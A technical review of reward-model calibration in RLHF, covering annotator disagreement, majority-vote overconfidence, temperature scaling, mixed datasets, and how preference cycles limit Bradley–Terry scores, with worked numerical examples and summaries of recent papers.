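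Afsharrad and colleagues describe the one-level moves as systematic noise, the kind produced by annotators who always overstate or understate their preferences. But in the experiment, each changed label moved up or down with equal probability, so most of the errors could cancel out. The result therefore does not show that the thresholds can compensate for a consistent bias, such as favouring whichever response comes first.

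These tests did not measure ECE either, but the researchers compared the size of errors when no noise was added. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same dataset put 433 RewardBench pairs in the wrong order, with an average score gap of 3.8 points, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong response. The new model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5. The researchers interpret this as better calibration. However, the new method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small, and it calculates probabilities from both the gap and the thresholds. The two models' gaps are therefore not on the same scale.

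## Is disagreement between annotators noise?

Some disagreement between annotators is noise, but a dataset with one label per pair cannot show how much. Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things from a response. Both causes can produce the same recorded preference rate, and a calibrated reward model only has to match that rate.

### Two populations with the same split

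Two populations of annotators can both split 50/50 between responses A and B for different reasons. In one, everyone is undecided and would choose A about half the time if asked repeatedly. In the other, half the people always choose A and half always choose B. The calibrated prediction is 50% for both, so a reliability diagram cannot distinguish them, however many different people label the pair.

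Either response will satisfy the undecided population, but a language model that always produces A will disappoint half of the divided one. If the developer knew which group a user belonged to, a personalised model could predict that user's choice with a Brier score of 0, compared with 0.25 for a calibrated prediction of 50%. Combining the rankings of people who differ in this way can also produce a preference cycle.

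### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that having annotators judge the same pair twice would separate the two populations. In their model, annotator i chooses A with a fixed probability p_i. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of all the p_i. An annotator who judges the same pair twice gives two different answers with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). The first probability minus the average of the second over all annotators equals twice the variance of p_i.

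Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as four times that variance, so that it runs from 0 to 1. This gives

disagreement between annotators − self-contradiction = τ/2

Different annotators disagree 50% of the time in both populations. Annotators in the undecided population also contradict themselves 50% of the time, so τ is 0, while those in the divided population never contradict themselves, so τ is 1.

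A dataset with one label per pair can't be used to measure how often annotators disagree with each other or with their own earlier labels. Labels from several people on the same pair give the first rate, but the second requires showing some pairs to the same annotator again and recording who gave each label. Estimating the average rates over a whole dataset takes little extra work. With 1,000 pairs judged by two people and 1,000 judged twice by one person, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about two percentage points.

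Classifying a single pair takes far more data. In the paper's simulations, 64 repeats or fewer were enough, but only when each pair also had 512 ordinary labels. The paper's theorem guarantees 95% reliability for one such pair only with about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 ordinary labels.

Repeats also help with the ambiguity from the previous section, where three combinations of preferences and random slips all gave a recorded rate of 74%.

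| Prefer A on reflection | Labels reversed by slips | Recorded share for A | Different annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 74% | 38% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% | 38% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 38% | 32% |

The table assumes that everyone has a firm preference on reflection, because asking annotators the same question twice doesn't show whether a changed answer was a slip or real indecision. The identity also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. Annotators who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes their disagreement with others look more persistent than it is.

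Persistent disagreement doesn't always reflect different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way every time adds to τ just as much as one with unusual tastes. They tested their results only on synthetic data.

### Choices without a tie option

In a third population, everyone finds A and B equally good but has to pick one, so they choose at random. The labels split 50/50 and people contradict themselves half the time, exactly as in the undecided population. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators abstain or declare a tie distinguishes the two populations.

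An uneven split can also include people with no preference. If 40% of people prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and split evenly, A gets 70% of forced choices (40% plus half of 60%). A model that predicts 70% is calibrated for forced choices, even though nobody prefers B.

Adding a tie button solves only part of the problem. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, notes that forcing annotators to choose between similar videos adds noise, but that it is also difficult to set a standard threshold for calling a tie. Without a shared threshold, one annotator may mark a tie where another marks a slight preference.

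How developers handle ties also changes the target. If they delete the ties in the example above, every remaining label favours A and the model learns a probability near 100%. That probability is right for people who have a preference, but 30 points too high for the next forced choice. A held-out set with its ties deleted would not show this error. Anthropic's practice of dropping the weakest preferences could have had a milder version of the same effect.

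### How majority votes create overconfidence

Many datasets with several labels per pair keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote become the same label. Halpern and colleagues describe this practice as typical of alignment datasets.

If 70% of people prefer A, the probability that at least three of five annotators choose A is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If 70% of people prefer response A, the majority of five randomly chosen annotators will pick A about 84% of the time. A model that correctly learns these majority labels will predict 84%, which is 14 points too high for the next individual. With nine annotators, the majority picks A 90% of the time, so a larger panel makes the overconfidence worse.

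| Share who prefer A | Majority of five picks A | Overconfidence | Prediction after halving the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 8 points | 59% |
| 70% | 84% | 14 points | 69% |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points | 91% |

The last column shows that this distortion is unusually easy to correct. Voting by five people roughly doubles every score gap, so temperature scaling with a constant of 2 almost restores the individual probabilities. Random flips are harder to correct because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. But the developer has to choose the constant using individual labels, because a model that has learned the majority labels already looks calibrated against them.

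Whether the vote does harm depends on why people disagreed. In the table of slips above, a majority of five annotators picks A about 89% of the time in every row. If 90% of people prefer A and slips reverse 20% of labels, the vote removes nearly all the effect of the slips. If 74% prefer A and nobody slips, the same vote makes the model 15 points overconfident.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a small artificial dataset of three clusters of points, where annotators split 70/30 on the middle cluster but agree on the others. The researchers trained a classifier on majority labels and fitted temperature scaling to majority labels too. The scaling lowered ECE measured against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE measured against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

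The fitted temperature was 0.62, which widened the gaps. Two more flexible corrections fitted to the same labels had almost the same individual-label ECE, 9.65% and 9.70%. If the clusters are the same size, a model certain of every majority label would be 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the data, giving an ECE of 10%. All three corrections came close to that 10%.

Tao and colleagues also tested classifiers on real data with many labels per example. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each small photograph. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first. The table gives the classifiers' ECE, measured against individual labels.

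| Dataset and model | No correction | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one random label per example | Temperature from all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Here the majority labels helped, because these models were overconfident even when measured against them. But a single label from a random annotator worked much better than the majority label from 51 or 100 annotators. Single labels are noisier for any one example, but over thousands of examples they reflect the right average rate of disagreement.

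One label per pair is enough to set a reward model's overall confidence, though it doesn't show why annotators disagree. This is consistent with Anthropic's good results on helpfulness, where each label was one crowdworker's choice.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for models that grade the severity of cyberbullying. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. A 12-parameter correction matched the spread of human answers equally well whether the researchers fitted it to one label per comment or to all five, with a Brier score of 0.146 in both cases.

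Their results also show that the benefit of individual labels is limited. Temperature scaling with majority labels alone closed half of the gap between the original model and the best achievable score, and the correction fitted to the full spread of labels raised that to 67%. On two other datasets, covering irony and abusive language, using the full spread added nothing. None of these experiments used reward models, although predicting a preference is also a classification problem, with two classes.

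### Mixing datasets with different standards

Disagreement can also arise between datasets. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on one of five preference datasets with models trained on all five. Two of the datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the others covered summaries, answers researched on the web and conversations with an assistant.

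With a 7-billion-parameter model, mixing the data lowered accuracy by at most about two points on any of the five test sets and raised it by almost five points on one. Calibration typically got worse on all five. This could happen even if the model were calibrated on the mixture as a whole. If annotators prefer the better response 90% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, a model that cannot distinguish the two datasets will predict 75%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

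Zeng and colleagues offer a different explanation. They divide each score into a part that reflects preferences shared by all the datasets and a part specific to one dataset. Training widens both parts, which produces extreme scores. Their method, MORE, reweights the datasets in every batch to limit growth in the dataset-specific part. On Anthropic's data, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.8% to 1.4%, while accuracy barely changed (72.4% to 72.3%).

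MORE also produced smaller score gaps, so some of the benefit may come from lower confidence. The researchers could have tested this by comparing MORE with temperature scaling, but they compared it with separate training, averaged scores and ordinary mixing. In a later experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model, ordinary mixing did less damage to calibration.

They also report that reward models with a lower ECE led to better language models. The evidence is weak, because win rates differed by less than one percentage point across the four reward models they compared. The language models also trained on the highest-scoring of four responses. Rescaling the gaps between scores would not have changed which response scored highest, so any real difference must have come from how the reward models ordered the responses.

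The study provides less evidence about annotators who disagree on the same pair. Text often shows which dataset a pair belongs to, so a large enough model can learn a separate standard for each dataset. But when two people disagree about identical text, a model without information about who is judging can do no better than predict the share of people who prefer each response.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

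The simplest approach is to train a Bradley–Terry model on the share of votes instead of the majority label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with four public datasets, and also trains models that predict a mean score and a standard deviation.

Halpern and colleagues instead train the set of voting reward functions described earlier, whose votes on each pair should split in the same proportions as the annotators' choices. One could approximate this split by drawing k annotators at random and including, for each, a reward function that matches their preferences. The mean squared error of the vote share would then be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, it would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

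Real datasets do not reveal anyone's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general. They therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, readjusting the weights after each addition.

The experiments tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human labels and one with scores from other models. Two to four models were often enough to beat the best possible single function that makes all-or-nothing predictions, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison leaves out the probabilities an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give.

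The method also assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference, so it represents any 50/50 split as two opposing camps. If every annotator is actually undecided, the votes still match the labels, but a developer who trained a separate language model for each reward function would be serving groups that do not exist.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, represent disagreement about a single response as a spread of scores, which can have several peaks. A frozen language model encodes the prompt and response, and a small network then starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives the spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* similarly argues that its probabilities over nine ratings, which can also have more than one peak, can represent disagreement.

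Human ratings often form separate groups. In the HelpSteer2 data that Wang and colleagues examined, several people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings for 43% of responses spanned at least two points, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings.

The model's scores followed this pattern to some extent. They had several peaks for 38% of responses whose human ratings were within one point of each other, 56% of those whose ratings spanned at least two points, and 63% of those whose ratings included both low and high values. Since the scores often had several peaks even when people nearly agreed, several peaks don't reliably show that people disagreed about a particular response.

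The researchers also used three measures of how far the scores were from the spread of human ratings. For helpfulness, their model was closer on all three than a baseline that predicts the same overall spread for every response. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two.

None of these figures measures calibration error. A direct test would compare the probability that A's sampled score exceeds B's with the share of people who prefer A. Wang and colleagues used such a probability to drop the least certain 30% of pairs, which raised accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons from 80.8% to 88.1%. The probabilities therefore rank pairs usefully by confidence, but they could still be too high or too low throughout.

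### When annotators are careless

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats some labels as unreliable evidence of what people want. It proposes checking whether annotators give the same answer at different times, under different framings and with the responses reordered. Developers would then give less weight to inconsistent annotators, and review or exclude pairs that get inconsistent answers.

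Removing inconsistent annotators is sensible when the inconsistency comes from carelessness. Suppose 20% of annotators click at random and 90% of the others prefer A. The recorded share for A is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82%, and removing the random clickers raises it to 90%. They would contradict themselves about half the time even on pairs with an obvious answer, so repeating a few easy pairs would identify them.

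Filtering by agreement with the majority is riskier. If 70% of careful annotators prefer A, removing the labels of those who choose B raises the recorded share to 100%. A self-consistency check would keep both groups, as long as each person makes the same choice each time. But it would also keep an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either. It could also wrongly penalise a careful annotator who sees many close pairs.

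Excluding inconsistent pairs also removes the pairs on which people are undecided, from which a reward model learns to predict 50%. The model's probabilities may be right on the remaining pairs, but it has to extrapolate to pairs where the preference is close.

Saravanan and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that annotators in real datasets often disagree because of unclear tasks, differences in response style or refusals to answer, rather than simple labelling mistakes. This suggests that carelessness is not the main explanation. Given a prompt for "a short summary" with no stated length, two careful annotators can reasonably prefer different responses, and each may make the same choice again when shown the same pair.

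Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Wang and colleagues report that in MultiPref, another dataset with several judgments per pair, annotators favoured opposite responses on 43% of pairs when judging helpfulness, but their judgments of harmlessness were fully consistent on 87% of pairs. Random clicking should reduce agreement on both. The contrast is not conclusive, because many pairs may contain nothing harmful, which makes a tie the easy answer even for an inattentive annotator.

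## Can cyclic preferences make a reward model miscalibrated?

Cyclic preferences always make some of a reward model's probabilities wrong, but the usual measures of calibration do not always detect these errors. The errors remain even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes, because the model gives each response a single score.

### Why no scores can represent a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model's scores can't order all three pairs correctly, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself.

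The Bradley–Terry formula adds a stricter condition, because the score gaps around any loop sum to zero:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each gap is the log-odds of a preference, so a reward model can match three preference probabilities exactly only if their log-odds also sum to zero. In a cycle all three log-odds are positive, so their sum cannot be zero. A larger network has the same limitation as long as it gives each response one number.

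### How cycles arise

One person can have cyclic preferences by weighing different features in different pairs. Suppose an annotator likes short responses but will accept a longer one if it is much more thorough. A is brief, B is longer and slightly more thorough than A, and C is longer and slightly more thorough than B. The annotator chooses A over B and B over C because the extra detail does not seem worth the length. But C is much more thorough than A, so the annotator chooses C over A.

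The psychologist Amos Tversky produced this pattern with gambles in 1969. His participants tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles had almost the same chance of winning, and the likelier win when the chances clearly differed.

A group can also have cyclic preferences even when each of its members is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century, and this can happen with as few as three voters.

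| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority.

People with consistent preferences cannot produce a much stronger cycle than this. Anyone who ranks the three responses agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%. Three majorities of 70% would add up to 210%, which is possible only if at least 10% of people have cyclic preferences themselves.

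The way developers collect labels can hide cycles in an individual labeler's preferences. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses at a time, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, although combining the rankings of several labelers can still produce one.

### How likely cycles become as responses multiply

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, scores can order every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The theorem does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, because it only requires the majority's choice to score higher, by any amount. They also show that, without ties, every cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three.

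They then calculate how likely a cycle is when at least three labelers each rank n responses. In the simplest version, each labeler picks one of all possible rankings at random. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as n grows.

When labelers rank responses at random, cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. With three labelers and three responses, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, each with the same chance of a cycle, so the probability of no cycle is at most (17/18)^10, or 56%. With 300 responses, it is at most 0.3%. The true probabilities are lower because this count leaves out overlapping triples.

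A second version of the theorem lets some responses be better than others by giving each response a weight that represents its quality. Each labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The same kind of bound holds if the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, although the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers. The limits keep the range of quality from growing with the number of responses, so a large set must contain many responses of similar quality.

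Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences. For calibration, this conclusion is too strong. In the second version, the probability that a new labeler ranks response i above response j is

w_i / (w_i + w_j)

where w_i and w_j are the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model whose scores are the logarithms of the weights would be perfectly calibrated to the next labeler. The cycles exist only in the majority votes of the particular panel, which differ by chance from the preferences of the population. If the panel members are the only people who matter, the cycles are a real obstacle. They don't show that a wider population has cyclic preferences.

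A whole population can have a true cycle, for example if each of the three voters represents a third of it. Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations had a cycle. Real preferences are not random in this way, so the figure does not estimate how common cycles are in practice.

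### What the best-fitting scores predict

Suppose annotators compare each pair in a cycle equally often and supply unlimited labels. The slope of the log-loss with respect to a response's score is that response's predicted number of wins minus its actual number. This slope is zero at the best fit, so each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

In a symmetric cycle, 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so all three win equally often and their best-fitting scores are equal. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for each pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

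The ECE is nevertheless zero, as it is for any model that gives every response the same score. The log-loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a model that predicts the true probabilities. However, an evaluator with one label per pair could not tell this cycle apart from pairs on which people are evenly split.

In an asymmetric cycle, the errors can raise the ECE. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A wins most often, followed by C and then B, so the reward model scores them in that order.

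| Preference | Share of people | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% | 20 points too low |
| A over C | 40% | 60% | 20 points too high |
| C over B | 40% | 60% | 20 points too high |

The errors are the same size because the model's predicted total wins for each response must match the total in the data. If the model predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict the same number of extra wins for A against C.

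With a separate bin for each distinct prediction, the ECE is 0.20. The model is underconfident at 70% and overconfident at 60%. With ten equal-width bins, the exact predictions of 69.7% and 60.3% fall into the same bin, so their errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.07.

The model's ranking is also worse than it could be. Its order of A, C, B agrees with 57% of individual labels, while A, B, C would agree with 63%. A language model trained purely to maximise the score would always produce A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

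Cycles do not always affect the top choice. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. Scores can still rank the fourth response first.

A cycle therefore always causes errors on individual pairs, but it causes measured miscalibration only when the errors at a given predicted probability don't cancel out.

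The result also depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose the data from the symmetric 70% cycle contains only comparisons of A with B and of B with C. A score gap of 0.85 fits each of these pairs exactly. The gap between A and C is then 1.69, so the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when only 30% do. Held-out comparisons of A with B and of B with C would not reveal this 54-point error. Real preference data is closer to this case than to the other two, because most responses appear in a single comparison and annotators rarely compare every pair in a cycle.

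### Why temperature scaling cannot correct the error

At the best fit, temperature scaling cannot lower the loss, because the errors weighted by the score gaps already sum to zero:

Σ (actual share − predicted share) × gap = 0

This follows from the condition on wins, which makes every response's excess wins zero. The sum is the total of each response's excess wins multiplied by its score, so it is also zero.

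In the asymmetric cycle, the gap is 0.834 between A and B, and 0.417 for each of the other two pairs. The sum is 0.20 × 0.834 − 0.20 × 0.417 − 0.20 × 0.417 = 0. Widening all the gaps slightly would improve the prediction for A and B, but would worsen the predictions for the other two pairs by the same amount together. In the symmetric cycle every gap is zero, so temperature scaling has no effect.

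The condition holds for a model that fits its data as well as scores allow, measured on pairs from the same source. It also means that a cycle alone cannot make such a model overconfident on every pair, because overconfidence on some pairs has to balance underconfidence on others, weighted by the gaps. If the model has also memorised labels, temperature scaling can correct the resulting overconfidence but not the errors from the cycle.

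More flexible corrections can lower the ECE without fixing the individual predictions. Isotonic regression, for example, can assign any probability to each gap, as long as wider gaps never get lower probabilities. In the asymmetric cycle, it would predict 90% for A over B and 50% for the other two pairs. The ECE would then be zero, but two of the three predictions would still be wrong by 10 points.

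### Separating the cyclic part of preferences

Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye showed in 2011 how to split pairwise preferences into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder. When the preferences are expressed as log-odds and every pair has data, each response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero for itself. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic remainder.

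For three responses, the remainder on each pair is one third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop. In the asymmetric cycle, it is 1.0.

| Preference | Log-odds | Part that scores can express | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (90%) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B over C (60%) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| C over A (60%) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

In the symmetric cycle, the log-odds are 0.85 on each pair and all of it is remainder.

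The scores from this split differ from those that training finds, because the split minimises squared errors in the log-odds, while training minimises log-loss. The split's scores imply that 77% of people prefer A to B, but the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 70%.

A non-zero remainder can occur without a cycle. In the earlier example of random label flips, true gaps of 3, 3 and 6 became recorded gaps of 1.22, 1.22 and 1.38. Around the loop these sum to 1.22 + 1.22 − 1.38 = 1.06, a remainder of 0.35 per pair. Yet the recorded majorities still favour A over B, B over C and A over C. A cycle appears only when the remainder is large enough to reverse a preference implied by the scores.

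The size of the remainder also depends on the scale used to measure preferences. Koriyama and Liang (2026) point out in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that preferences following the Bradley–Terry formula have no remainder when measured in log-odds. Measuring them as probabilities minus one half leaves a small remainder because the logistic curve bends.

They use the size of the remainder to work out when cycles would change the final language model. They compare RLHF with two methods that work directly from pairwise preferences. One is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that people would prefer to an opponent's. The other is their own method, which repeatedly replaces a response with a new sample, favouring samples that people prefer to it. When the remainder is small, the first step of both methods nearly matches RLHF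 with each response's average log-odds as its reward. From the second step on, both methods add the same small correction for the remainder. An ordinary reward model should therefore lose little if preferences are only slightly cyclic. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how large the remainder is in real data.

### How contradictory labels limit confidence

Cycles can also prevent a different kind of miscalibration, in which score gaps keep widening because the model can order every training pair correctly. Ford proved in 1957 that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are finite only if no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest.

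Suppose A beats B once and B beats C once. A has won its only comparison and C has lost its only one, so training pushes their scores apart without limit and the model approaches 100% confidence on both pairs. Adding a third label, in which C beats A, makes the preferences cyclic. Each response now has one win and one loss, so the best-fitting scores are equal and every prediction falls to 50%.

Longer loops have the same effect. If ten responses form a chain in which each beats the next, the model's predictions for all nine adjacent pairs approach 100%. Adding a single label in which the last response beats the first moves all ten predictions to 50%.

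A prediction of 50% is exactly right if people are undecided and the loop arose by chance. If they really prefer the labeled winner of each comparison 70% of the time, the prediction is off by 20 points, less than the 30-point error of a model that is certain of each label.

This protection has limits in real reward models. Ford's condition assumes that each response's score can be set independently, while a language model calculates scores from shared features. Such a model still cannot match every label in a loop, but the score gaps for pairs outside the loop can keep growing. And when each response appears in only one comparison, the data contains no loops.

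A reward model can memorise its training labels even when preferences between kinds of response are cyclic. Annotators might prefer a brief response to a balanced one on one prompt, a balanced response to a thorough one on a second, and a thorough response to a brief one on a third. These comparisons involve six different texts, so a large enough model can give them six unrelated scores, fit all three labels and become overconfident about each.

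### Models that can represent cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model, each response has two numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and an angle. The log-odds that people prefer response i to response j are

length_i × length_j × sin(angle_i − angle_j)

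Three arrows of equal length, pointing 120 degrees apart, represent a cycle in which each response beats the next with the same probability. At a length of 0.99, that probability is 70%, which reproduces the symmetric cycle exactly. Two numbers per response are enough to represent the preferences among any three responses, including the asymmetric cycle. Larger sets may need more pairs of numbers, and the model then adds up one such term for each pair, weighted according to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the tips of all the arrows lie on a straight line.

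Other models represent cycles by taking two responses as input together, but they need a separate run for every pair, and the response they favor may change when the order is swapped. The General Preference Model runs once per response, and swapping the order always changes the predicted probability that the first response is preferred from p to 1 − p.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles using four small datasets they built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several criteria. They chose sets of three responses in which the first beats the second on one criterion, the second beats the third on another, and the third beats the first on yet another. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63% correctly.

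No set of scores can get more than two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so the maximum accuracy for Bradley–Terry is 67%. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to that maximum, although the paper compares them to random guessing. The test also switches criteria from pair to pair, so it shows that a model can represent a cycle, but not that any annotator has cyclic preferences.

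In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). Its log-odds are an ordinary score gap plus a term from the General Preference Model, much like the split described above. They argue that this makes it easier to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Two-number arrows cannot represent such a response, because the arrows in the cycle point all the way around the circle and a response can only beat those in one half of it. HRC can represent it by giving it a high score.

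Four numbers per response can also solve this problem in the paper's example. The paper claims that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle makes it impossible to represent a response that beats all its members. But the proof fixes the vectors for the cycle's responses in advance, and other vectors give the same preferences and allow such a response.

In practice, HRC's two parts overlap. The second part is purely cyclic only if its lists of numbers average to zero across responses. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53 out of a possible 1. The second part therefore also included some ordinary ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

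Both groups trained their models on the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons. The table shows the average benchmark accuracy of the best version of each model.

| Benchmark and size of base model | Trained by | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, 2 billion | Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
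| RewardBench, 8 billion | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The General Preference Model's largest gain over the Bradley–Terry model shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained both. Most of the change came from the Bradley–Terry model, which scored about five points higher when retrained. Huang and colleagues used the same temperature in the loss for every model, while Zhang and colleagues describe a temperature only for their own model, which may explain part of the difference.

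HRC's gains are also small compared with the effect of other design choices. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, removing the limit on the length of the arrows from the larger version of HRC raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the full model's best result. Huang and colleagues also highlight HRC's lead of 74.51% to 73.53% in the benchmark's Ties category. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, in which case the lead would be one question.

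These gains probably don't come from representing cycles. Both benchmarks mainly test whether a model prefers the responses that their builders consider correct or better, and ordinary scores can express such preferences. The extra numbers may help for other reasons, for instance by making the model easier to train.

Neither paper measured calibration. They report accuracy and the quality of language models trained with the new preference models, but no ECE, reliability diagram or held-out log-loss. A calibration test would have to account for the temperature of 0.1 in the training loss, which makes the model's probability σ(10 × score) rather than σ(score).

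These models do not give each response a single score to maximise, so they also require a different way of training the language model. Liu and colleagues show that Nash learning settles on one response only if a majority prefers it to every alternative, and otherwise produces a mixture of responses. In the asymmetric cycle, the language model would produce C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each, whereas maximising Bradley–Terry scores would make it produce A every time.

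A model that can represent cycles avoids the errors that come from giving each response a single score, but it loses the protection of Ford's condition. Suppose the data contains one label for each pair in a loop of three responses. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for every pair. The General Preference Model can fit every label, and with arrows of length 1 and a temperature of 0.1 it reaches 99.98% confidence in each. If people have no preference between the responses and the loop arose by chance, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and the General Preference Model is off by nearly the maximum of 50 percentage points.

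## How common are preference cycles, and how many come from noise?

Language model judges produce preference cycles in roughly 5% to 15% of tested cases. Random error in the comparisons could produce rates of this size without any true cycles. Comparable rates for human annotators are hard to find, so estimates of the harm to calibration must rely mostly on data from language models.

### How many cycles noise alone produces

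Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and an annotator records each comparison correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. In one, the annotator errs only on A versus C, which has probability p²(1 − p). In the other, the annotator gets A versus C right and both other pairs wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². The sum is

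P(cycle) = p(1 − p)

An annotator who is right 90% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of triples, and one who is right 80% of the time produces a cycle in 16%. An annotator who flips a coin produces a cycle in 25%. Blin assumed coin-flip choices in an early analysis of voting cycles in 1973. Liu, Long and colleagues object that this assumption fits real preferences poorly, partly because it lets individuals hold preferences that no ranking could produce.

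If the true order is A, B, C, noise cannot raise the rate of cycles above 25% as long as people choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. Choice theorists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity, and the Bradley–Terry formula always satisfies it. A true cycle can exceed the 25% limit. For example, in the symmetric 70% cycle from the previous section, labeling each pair once produces a cycle 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A rate below 25% is harder to interpret, because a few true cycles among many clear-cut triples could also produce it.

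The baseline cycle rate is lower when errors fall mainly on pairs with close scores. For example, if the true scores of three responses differ by 1, 1 and 2, labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula are right 78% of the time on average and form a cycle in 13% of triples. The same number of errors spread evenly across the pairs would form a cycle in 17% of triples.

The measured rate of cycles also depends on what researchers count. Some tests consider three responses, A, B and C, only when B beats either A or C and loses to the other, because only then can the comparison between A and C complete a cycle. Others count sets of four responses that contain at least one cycle.

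| Comparisons recorded correctly | Triples with a cycle | Chains that close into a cycle | Sets of four with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 23% | 25% |
| 80% | 16% | 36% | 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 63% |

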